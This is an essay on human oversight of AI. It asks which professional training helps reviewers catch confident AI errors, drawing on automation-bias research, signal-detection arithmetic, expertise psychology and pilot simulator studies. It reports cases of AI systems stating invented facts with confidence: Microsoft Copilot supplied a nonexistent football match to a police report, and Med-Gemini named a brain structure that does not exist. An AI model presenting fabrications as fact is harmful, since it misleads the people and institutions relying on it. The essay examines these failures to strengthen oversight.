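# Which professional training produces experts who can catch confident AI errors

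## What it means to catch a confident AI error

Organisations that use artificial intelligence for serious work usually keep a person to check its output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for such human oversight wherever the risks are high. This arrangement assumes that a trained person will notice when the machine is wrong. That assumption is least secure for confident errors, which are wrong outputs that the machine presents with no sign of doubt or with high stated confidence. Some professions have spent decades teaching their members to check instruments, documents and each other's work, so one might expect those members to be good at catching such errors. Whether they are is an empirical question, and answering it first requires some definitions.

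A West Midlands Police report from October 2025 contains a clear example. The English force was advising a local safety group on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham. The commander's report listed Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as a Europa Conference League game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such game took place. An interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable had told Parliament that the force did not use AI, but later admitted the Copilot error, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The safety group had first advised against admitting the supporters eight days before the report's date,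 so the invented match does not explain that advice. But the group's chair meant to rely on the report to reconsider the question.

The false sentence named an opponent, a competition and a date, and nothing in its wording looked wrong. Checking it would have been easy. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on that date and won 1-0, in testimony that Commsrisk reproduces. He added that he would have expected someone to ask the Metropolitan Police how the supposed London fixture had gone. The Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" on the information it received, including false information from AI.

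### Deciding to check, and checking successfully

To catch that error, someone had to decide to check the sentence, and the check had to succeed. A successful check requires evidence that doesn't depend on the machine and a reviewer with enough skill to read it. Here the evidence was a fixture list that anyone can read, so the only failure was that nobody decided to check. Cooke found that some of the report's material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the intelligence commander had no part in preparing it.

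Other errors are hard to see even for someone who is looking. In a 2024 Google paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, a model's description of a head scan mentioned the "basilar ganglia", a brain structure that does not exist. The Verge reported that nobody at Google noticed until the neurologist Bryan Moore pointed it out. Google calls it a misspelling of "basal ganglia", which do exist. A reader who doesn't know anatomy has no reason to question the term. Moore took both steps at once, because the knowledge that made him check the term also showed him it was wrong.

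People usually hope that an expert will notice when something looks wrong and then check it, but this is unreliable when the error is plausible and the reviewer is busy. A profession can also train its members to check by rule, such as by looking up every cited case, so that the decision to check doesn't depend on the output looking suspicious. The reviewer still has to do the check well, and more training would fix only some of the things that can stop a reviewer from detecting the relevant cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several of these, including a badly designed interface, too little time, flagging attention and gaps in training.

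Both that framework and Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection task. The idea comes from research on perception, where an observer trying to tell a faint signal from background noise can miss a signal or report one that is not there. Measuring how well someone reviews AI output therefore requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The catch rate means little alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

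### Names for the ways review fails

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong machine recommendation despite contradictory evidence, or without checking that evidence. The invented football match led to a commission error. So did the faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office, which was not AI. According to the paper, its users accepted the errors despite substantial evidence against them. As a result of the faulty software, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

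Automation complacency is a lapse of attention in which a person checks an automated system less often than its failures warrant, usually while busy with something else. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

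Reviewers also make the opposite error, underweighting, which means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. Underweighting can do as much damage as automation bias but gets less attention, perhaps because a person who overrules a computer looks diligent.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving 25, but also overturns 5% of the 950 correct outputs, creating about 47 new errors. The total is now about 72, so the review has made the results worse. If the reviewer catches the same share of errors but overturns only 2% of the correct outputs, there are 19 new errors and the total falls to 44.

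Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Review reduces the number of errors when

c × e > f × (1 − e).

The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils. Rearranged, the condition is c / f > (1 − e) / e. At an error rate of 5%, the right side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. The first reviewer above has a ratio of 10, and the second has a ratio of 25.

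The required ratio climbs steeply as the machine improves:

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Ratio c / f that review must exceed | False override rate at which a 50% catch rate stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 0.05% |

Reviewing habits that suited a mediocre system can therefore do harm with a good one. To keep helping, the reviewer has to overrule the better system only on strong evidence. General wariness of machines won't work, because the reviewer would also doubt correct outputs, which far outnumber the errors. This lends some support to the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning (EDPS, 2025) that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently produce better outcomes.

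The condition assumes that every catch leads to a correct answer and that every false override creates an error. This is always true of yes-or-no questions, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, but it often fails elsewhere. A lawyer who strikes out an invented case still has to find a real one, and a doctor who doubts a correct reading may order a second test and lose only time. The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. With an error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 2%, a reviewer catches 5 errors per 1,000 outputs and overturns about 20 correct answers. The review is then worthwhile only if a missed error is at least four times as harmful as a false override, which may well be true in cancer screening but probably isn't in sorting invoices.

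### What displayed confidence does to reviewers

A high stated confidence should help reviewers put their effort where it is needed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually respond. In July 2024, the researchers recruited 1,501 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population, and asked each of them to judge 30 statements from Wikipedia as true or false. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, obtained from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, without internet access. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities against the known answers, so that about 90% of the statements marked 90% were true, and they told participants this.

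On average, the participants got 73.5% right, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have scored by always following GPT-4o. They did better than GPT-4o where the displayed probability was 50%, and so no help, getting 62% right. Where the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it, because they overruled it too often in the cases where it was most reliable.

They also checked less in those cases. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed probability was 100% than when it was 50%. A second round in September 2024 collected 80,000 judgments under five arrangements, allowing comparison with people who saw no AI assessment of individual statements. Displaying a probability above 75% cut the time per statement by 7 seconds and the use of outside sources by almost 11 percentage points, while displaying a middling probability cut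 the time by only 1 second. The reduced effort made people's own judgments only modestly worse, mainly on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the excessive overruling to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's probability roughly the weight it deserved, but gave far too much weight to their own impressions. Of the statements they declared certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the slight neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. An earlier experiment by Agarwal and others found the reverse in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but discounted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this may be a general difference between professionals and amateurs. That is a guess from two quite different tasks,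 but it implies that different people could need different training to correct the same underweighting of AI.

Practice barely improved participants' accuracy, although they saw the correct answer after every statement. That feedback should have made the task a "kind" learning environment, one in which experience matches the situations where people will use it.

The experiment does not give a catch rate for confident errors, because its accuracy figures combine catches with false overrides, and many pairs of rates fit the same total. In one arrangement of the second round, people who saw a probability of 81% were right 78% of the time, 3 points worse than the machine. If they caught half of its errors, they must have overturned about 15% of its correct answers; if they caught fewer, they overturned fewer. Calibration matters even more. The confidence shown to these participants matched the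 machine's accuracy on average, whereas the officer who read that Maccabi had played West Ham saw only a fluent sentence, and nobody had measured how well the fluency of Copilot's sentences predicted their truth.

For the same reason, the paper's preferred arrangement does not transfer easily. In the second round, accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI alone decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest after seeing its probability. People who judged every statement with the AI's help scored 72.3%. Under the more accurate arrangement, no human reviews the AI's confident errors. This is sensible when the probabilities are calibrated, because fewer errors slip through than reviewers would have added. If the displayed confidence is much higher than the accuracy, the arrangement removes the last check on the outputs that need one.

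The paper also illustrates the previous section's arithmetic by using the response pattern from 2024 to predict what would happen if people reviewed stronger models. With GPT-4o, human review of every case would raise accuracy slightly, from 73.3% to 74.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 with web access, it would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. The calculation uses the same reviewers in both cases, so the difference comes from the models alone. In practice, people may well behave differently towards a model they know to be better.

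### Why catch rates from different professions do not form a ranking

Catch rates alone can't show whether pilots, radiologists or lawyers are better at reviewing AI output. One reason is that the effect of a review also depends on how often the system errs. For example, one reviewer might catch 80% of errors from a system that is wrong 1% of the time, while another catches 40% from a system that is wrong 20% of the time. If both also overturn 2% of correct outputs, then per 1,000 outputs the first reviewer increases the number of errors from 10 to about 22, while the second reduces it from 200 to 136.

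The errors also differ in plausibility. Researchers who plant mistakes in an experiment choose how obvious to make them, so a high catch rate may mean the mistakes were easy to spot. Experts also differ in what evidence they can check. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but a radiologist may have only the scan that the AI has already analyzed, and a forecaster has to wait for tomorrow's weather. The count of errors can be unreliable too. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answers and judged that 12 of those answers were wrong or ambiguous. A reviewer who sided with the model in those 12 cases would have been counted as missing an error.

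A search found no study that gave several professions the same task. A fair one would be hard to design, because a task that suits auditors would test pilots outside their training, and a task equally unfamiliar to everyone would test hardly any professional skill. The closest evidence is a comparison across two separate studies. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, tested physicians on evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. According to Digital Health Insights, the results closely mirrored those of the team's earlier study with lay people.

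## When experience produces judgment that can be trusted

Without a direct comparison between professions, predicting which will do well has to start with what psychologists know about how experts acquire judgment. Psychologists disagreed for decades about how good that judgment is. One school studied firefighters, nurses and military officers at work and was impressed by their judgment. Another compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and usually found the experts less accurate. In 2009 Gary Klein, a leading figure in the first school, and Daniel Kahneman, a leading figure in the second, tried to work out together when each school was right in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*.

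### How fire commanders decide

Klein's school calls its approach naturalistic decision-making, because it studies decisions in the settings where people make them. Its best-known early work is on firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about incidents that had tested them. The researchers identified 156 decision points in these incidents, moments when the officer could have done something else. They had expected the officers to compare at least two options, but saw evidence of this at fewer than 12% of the points. At 127 of the 156, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision.

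From these interviews the researchers drew the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander takes in cues, such as the color of the smoke and the type of building, and matches the scene to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many earlier fires.
2. The prototype brings with it expectations about what will happen next and a queue of possible actions, with the most typical one at the front.
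3. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place.
4. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander moves to the next action in the queue.

One officer went through most of this in under a minute while a semi-conscious woman hung from a sign support under a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was lying face down. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind. He never compared two options side by side. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that he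 could have tied a plain rope to her wrists.

Another case comes closer to catching an error. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than expected, and the house grew very hot and oddly quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues explain that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

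The firefighter had a mismatch to react to, but the false sentence about Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham contained none. Experts may therefore not react to bad AI output as the firefighter did, though people hope they will.

The fireground study describes how experienced people decide, but it provides much less evidence about how often they are right. The officers recalled incidents afterward, and the researchers inferred part of what they coded and did not try to score whether the decisions were correct. The study also hints that experienced people rely less on recognition in unfamiliar situations. Recognition accounted for 117 of 134 decision points at other incidents, but only 10 of 22 at an oil pumping station fire that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had met. The crews there had more time and usually decided in groups, which may explain part of the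 difference.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care provide better evidence of accuracy. Kahneman and Klein recount that some nurses could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't say how they knew, but interviewers eventually drew out the cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The interviewers then used the cues to teach new nurses.

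### Why the skeptics distrusted experts

The skeptical school, known as "heuristics and biases", goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing the predictions of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate almost every time, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A 2000 review of 136 such comparisons found that the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

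People's judgments are unreliable partly because they give different answers to the same case on different days. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians, then compared how accurately the clinician and the formula diagnosed new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same case.

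As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) explained that it arises because people predict whichever outcome best resembles the evidence, and neglect how reliable the evidence is and how common the outcome is. They found this in both sophisticated and naive subjects. According to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

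Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often comes from how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. Thin evidence that all points one way makes people too sure, and they then state their judgment so firmly that others believe it too readily. They were writing about human experts, but their account also describes confident AI errors rather well.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

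Both men accepted that intuition is recognition, meaning that a cue brings back a memory that contains the answer. It follows that intuition must meet two conditions to deserve trust.

The environment must be valid, meaning that the cues a person can observe have stable links to what happens. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign of it. A share price gives the public no useful sign of where it will go next, because traders would already have acted on any such sign. A valid environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where players lose many good bets but better bets pay off more often.

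People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Someone who lacks either condition can still succeed by luck and mistake it for skill. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise assessing the environment in which experts judge and their history of learning it, rather than asking them how sure they are.

In *Competence in experts*, the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about expertise partly because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers looked at experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists looked at experts on static subjects such as physics. His review, as Kahneman and Klein summarize it, found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors,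 photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group had the advantage of predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and subject matter that stays the same. Feedback also seems to reduce overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, who regularly learn how their judgments turned out, show little of it.

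Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are expert at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid customer bills but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in professional life. Shanteau's lists need to be applied with care here because they are based on how people perform the traditional tasks of their profession, and reviewing a machine's output may be a different skill.

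Kahneman and Klein never agreed on how often experts' intuitions lack skill, and they continued to differ in their attitudes to algorithms. When people resist an algorithm or it works badly in practice, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see a reason for doubt. They also had different experts in mind. Klein was thinking of people who notice when a case is strange while doing a familiar task. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply their knowledge to a task they have never mastered and feel just as confident. A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis could be either. Both agreed that algorithms need human supervision, and that people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

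### How feedback can teach the wrong lesson

Quick and plentiful feedback can still mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. His forecasts were always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them with typhoid.

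Hogarth and colleagues explain such cases by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind when the two settings match, apart from random noise, and wicked when they differ systematically. The physician learned from patients he had touched, but he used the lesson to judge which patients were already infected before he touched them. Every new patient seemed to confirm his method, and more experience made him more confident and more dangerous.

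The 2015 paper uses the example of a manager who hires people based on a test to illustrate the possible matches and mismatches. The last column adds a counterpart for each from the review of machine output.

| How the settings compare | The hiring manager | A reviewer of machine output |
|---|---|---|
| They match | The test predicts performance perfectly | Every error comes to light, and future errors look like past ones |
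| They match apart from noise | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Every output gets a follow-up, but the follow-up is sometimes mistaken |
| Learning leaves out some cases | Low scorers never get the job, so the manager never sees their work | Nobody follows up the outputs that the reviewer approved |
| Learning includes cases that no longer occur | The best graduates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | A new version of the system no longer makes the old, obvious errors |
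| Learning is distorted by what people do | New hires get special help, so they perform well whatever their ability | Colleagues copy an approved error into other records, which then seem to confirm it |
| The settings have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks | The reviewer goes by fluency |

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) point out in their review *Behavioral Decision Theory* that an employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. If most applicants are good anyway, or if the job itself makes people good at it, the employer sees a string of successful hires and credits their own judgment. They had already built a formal model of this process, in which people became and remained confident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

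The same thing can happen to someone who reviews a good machine. Suppose that 1% of its outputs are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will find that 99% of the approved outputs were correct. A colleague who catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct output will find that 99.5% were correct. Only the colleague has any skill at catching errors, but a difference of half a percentage point is hard to notice in ordinary work.

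Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. Their tips seem to confirm his belief, but the better service may be the reason they tip well. He could test his judgment by serving some unpromising customers well and some promising ones badly, but he might lose money. Reviewers face a similar choice. To learn how many errors they miss, they would have to recheck outputs they have already approved, which takes time that nobody has set aside.

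### Skilled at the work, untrained on the machine

A profession can therefore offer good conditions for learning its own task but poor ones for learning when to distrust a machine. Ordinary professional experience trains people to check a machine's answers well, since it teaches them to read the scan, the ledger or the statute. It is less useful for learning when to distrust the machine, because a good system's errors are rare, may be unlike any that human colleagues made, and in many cases never come to light.

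Imagine a professional who reviews 100 outputs a day, of which one is wrong. If one in ten of these errors later comes to light, perhaps because a customer complains or a treatment fails, the reviewer gets 22 lessons from 22,000 outputs in a year of 220 working days. If the errors fall into five kinds, the reviewer gets about four lessons a year on each, and a new version of the system may make some of them obsolete. A lesson may also arrive weeks after the reviewer has forgotten the case.

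The number of lessons a reviewer gets per day is n × e × r, where n is the number of outputs per day, e the machine's error rate and r the share of errors that someone exposes. A more accurate machine therefore provides fewer lessons, even though its reviewers need to be better at telling its errors from its correct outputs. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a reviewer who got one lesson every 10 working days will get one every 100, or about two a year.

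Skill at the profession's own task may not fill the gap. Larrick and Feiler report that expertise hardly transfers from one field to another, and even within a field it depends on familiar patterns. Chess masters can memorize a position from a real game at a glance, but they do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random. Professional knowledge should help most when a machine error breaks a familiar pattern, as "basilar ganglia" did for a neurologist, and least when the error fits the pattern.

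Even a correct description can make an expert perform worse. In a 2004 study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of the features in the photographs, or from the list followed by the photograph. Every listed feature was present, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Trainees did better when they read the list before looking. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse, apparently because the list disrupted a practiced way of examining skin that already led them to the right features. The study did not involve AI, but many AI tools also give experts a description before they have looked for themselves.

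### What people do when failures seem unlikely

Laboratory work on automation supports part of this argument. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people run a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a malfunction. Those whose system varied in reliability over time detected 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for those whose system's reliability stayed constant.

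When participants only had to monitor the engines, they detected failures efficiently under both arrangements. They evidently knew what a failure looked like, so the low detection rate came from not looking, as the definition of automation complacency would suggest. This limits what the experiment can show about experts and plausible errors, because a malfunction on an engine gauge is plain to anyone who looks, whereas a false medical finding may survive a careful reading. The experiment also complicates the argument from scarce lessons. Participants with the constant system met repeated failures and still missed most of them, so meeting failures is not enough to keep people watchful, and unpredictability seems to matter too.

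Most failures in real work are rarer than that. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three tasks, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. They were also worse at noticing it than people watching for engine malfunctions without automation. Their attention declined within half an hour without a failure, and a reviewer at work may go weeks without one.

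### Whether a profession can supply its own feedback

Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a business publication, argues that kindness is not a permanent property of a field. A field is ill-structured when the same concept takes a different form in almost every case, as "competitive advantage" does in business, but people in such a field may still get good feedback. The essay takes an example from Hogarth's 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, in which emergency-room doctors treat patients and then send them home or to another ward, so they rarely find out what happened next. Medicine has valid cues, but these doctors rarely learn whether they read them correctly. A hospital could change this by sending the outcomes back to them.

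The objection is right about the theory, and it applies to machine errors too. In the earlier example, only one error in ten was discovered, but that share depends on how people work. A reviewer who checks all 100 outputs against independent evidence finds the day's error immediately, and so can learn from an error every day instead of every ten days. Reviewers can also share what they find. If 20 reviewers tell each other about every error discovered, they hear of two a day, although they still miss the errors that nobody discovered.

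Measures that take less work achieve less. Suppose the reviewer rechecks 10 of the 100 outputs each day, chosen at random. This finds about one error every ten days, which raises the total to about one lesson every five days. Planting known errors among the real outputs would give a lesson every day with little extra work, and some training programs do expose people to failures on purpose. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones, or reviewers will learn to catch the errors that trainers think of instead.

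Feedback also can't make up for a lack of validity. If nothing in a fluent paragraph distinguishes a true statement from a false one, no amount of practice at reading such paragraphs will teach the difference, and the reviewer has to look outside the text. Commoncog suggests that investors have made a wicked field somewhat kinder by keeping journals of their decisions. The essay notes that such journals are common among investors but gives no evidence that they improve stock picks. In the Wikipedia experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, feedback barely helped, but participants judged only 30 statements each in the first round, far too few to build expertise, so the result is weak evidence against the objection. It fits the more modest claim of Hogarth and colleagues, who say that a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuition but do not say it is enough.

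### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, years of experience should help people catch errors that break their profession's patterns, but help much less with plausible ones. How well members of a profession catch errors should depend mainly on how soon and how often they learn that a particular machine output was wrong, and less on prestige or length of training.

Weather forecasters probably do best, because they soon find out whether they were right to overrule the computer. Software engineers probably learn quickly about errors that crash a program, but slowly about flaws that no test reveals. Lawyers can look up a case in minutes, so when an invented one gets through, probably nobody looked it up. Seniority is therefore likely to offer little protection without a habit of checking. Auditors are probably better at comparing an AI's figures with the ledger than at questioning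 a persuasive explanation for them.

Pilots can check the automation against their instruments, but they see few serious failures in ordinary flying. When they miss an error, it will probably be because their attention slipped, unless their training includes staged failures. Radiologists probably learn little from routine work if nobody follows up the scans that both they and the software called clear. Teachers may find it hardest to learn from experience, because a wrong judgment about a pupil can go uncorrected for years.

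Some of these predictions could easily be wrong. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a profession in which people rarely hear about machine errors, yet senior members still catch many more plausible errors than beginners do, without rejecting more correct outputs.

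## Airline pilots and air traffic controllers

In flight simulator studies since the early 1990s, pilots have been worse at catching automation errors than their training would suggest. Airlines have had trained experts work with automation for decades and, unlike most employers, also have them rehearse its failures. If people missed machine errors mainly because they lacked practice with them, pilots would be unusually good at catching them.

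### What the training supplies

Airline pilots go back to the simulator for training and checks throughout their careers, typically once or twice a year. The instructor simulates failures of engines, instruments and hydraulic pumps that many pilots will never see in service. Because the instructor chose the fault, the pilot can learn within minutes whether the response was right, feedback that ordinary flying can't supply.

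In the air, the two pilots check each other. One flies while the other monitors the instruments and calls out deviations, and both should confirm they have the right engine before shutting one down. Much of this practice comes from reforms that began in the late 1970s. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation for medicine, it took decades of accident investigations and advocacy to convince manufacturers and policymakers that safety required investment in people as well as technology.

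Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence. In the United States, these reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. AIN's *The Problem with Automation* (2021) quotes a pilot who complained of "too many different functions that control airspeed and descent rates", and another whose crew missed a required altitude by 1,000 feet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), this commonly happens when a controller changes the runway late, the pilots reprogram the flight management system (the computer that holds the route), and they fail to notice that the altitude limits for the descent are no longer in it. Reports like these let other crews learn from errors that only one crew would otherwise know about.

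Pilots have plenty of independent evidence too, including engine gauges, the altimeter, the feel of the controls and often the view outside. Air traffic controllers can read the radar picture without help from software that predicts collisions. So both professions seem to have what a reviewer needs.

### Engines that were not on fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) used a simulated engine emergency to compare paper checklists with electronic ones, some of which sensed the state of the aircraft and ticked off items automatically. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots followed the automated checklist's incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

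These percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what seems to be the same NASA simulation, with twelve crews from one airline and three types of checklist. If four crews used each type, the famous result is three crews out of four against one out of four.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published a fuller study of professional pilots, who flew simulated trips with modern electronic displays. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

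The pilots knew the right rule but did not follow it. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thus rejected a possible defense of their actions, that it might be sensible to act on a doubtful warning because a real engine fire can destroy an aircraft and an airliner can fly on without one engine.

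The simulator checks may even have contributed. If nearly all the fire warnings in a pilot's training are genuine, the pilot practices shutting down the engine but rarely practices doubting the warning. In Hogarth's terms, the learning leaves out some of the cases that matter. This is a guess about what those pilots had practiced, but it would explain why rehearsing aircraft failures did so little to prepare them for the false warning in the experiment.

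Afterwards, 67% of the pilots remembered at least one cue confirming the fire, although no such cue had appeared. The researchers called this phantom memory. It seriously hinders learning from experience, because a pilot who remembers a second sign of fire will conclude that the decision was sound. It also makes incident reports less reliable, since they depend on what the crew recalls. A simulator can correct the memory by replaying what the displays showed, but in ordinary work perhaps nobody will check.

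Phantom memory also makes it harder to tell what kind of mistake the pilots made. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person doesn't look at the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Better scanning habits would help with the weak form, but people who show the strong form have to learn to overrule the machine. Asking pilots whether they looked at the evidence won't settle which form it was if two-thirds of them remember evidence that was never there.

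### What nobody notices when no alarm sounds

The 1998 study also included events that appeared on the instruments but were not announced by the automation. Pilots missed 55% of them. All the pilots had automation, so that figure alone can't show whether they would have done better without it.

A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who flew a basic simulator with and without a computer that prompted them. According to Aviation Today, half of the 80 volunteers had the computer and gauges, and the other half had only the gauges. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were 100% reliable, and told those with the computer that it was very reliable but not infallible. Volunteers with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. Those without it missed 3% of the same events, so the gauges were easy enough to read. When the computer gave a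 wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Singh and colleagues (1998) found that pilots detected more automation failures than nonpilots but still became complacent. The Flight Safety Foundation's everyday examples are consistent with this, since the altitude is displayed the whole time while the crew is busy with something else.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 study for the finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This result is tentative because it comes from one group of volunteers in one simulator, and experienced pilots also differ from newer ones in age and in the aircraft they learned on. One possible explanation is that pilots with thousands of uneventful hours using the same system have learned, correctly, that checking it rarely reveals a problem. A loss of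 unaided skill seems a less likely cause, since the Flight Safety Foundation reports a study of 16 airline pilots whose instrument scanning remained strong even if they seldom practiced it.

Mosier (2009) offers another explanation in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, arguing that intuition suited to the physical world doesn't work in an electronic cockpit. Pilots of older aircraft judged the physical world from uncertain cues, such as the look of the runway, and practice made that judgment quick and intuitive. In an electronic cockpit, pilots have to work out whether the modes, settings and readings are consistent with each other. If Mosier is right, the recognition that served Klein's fire commanders well could mislead pilots, because a fire message brings to mind the whole familiar pattern of an engine fire, including signs that aren't there.

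In the 1998 study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is encouraging, but the researchers found it only after the main comparison showed no significant difference, and careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. The finding is not evidence that airlines can train pilots to feel accountable.

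A second pilot is not enough protection on its own. Mosier's group later found omission and commission errors in two-person crews as well as in people working alone, and the 1992 checklist experiment had also used full crews. Two people who read the same message on the same screen are not independent checks on it, so the second pilot helps only by looking at something else.

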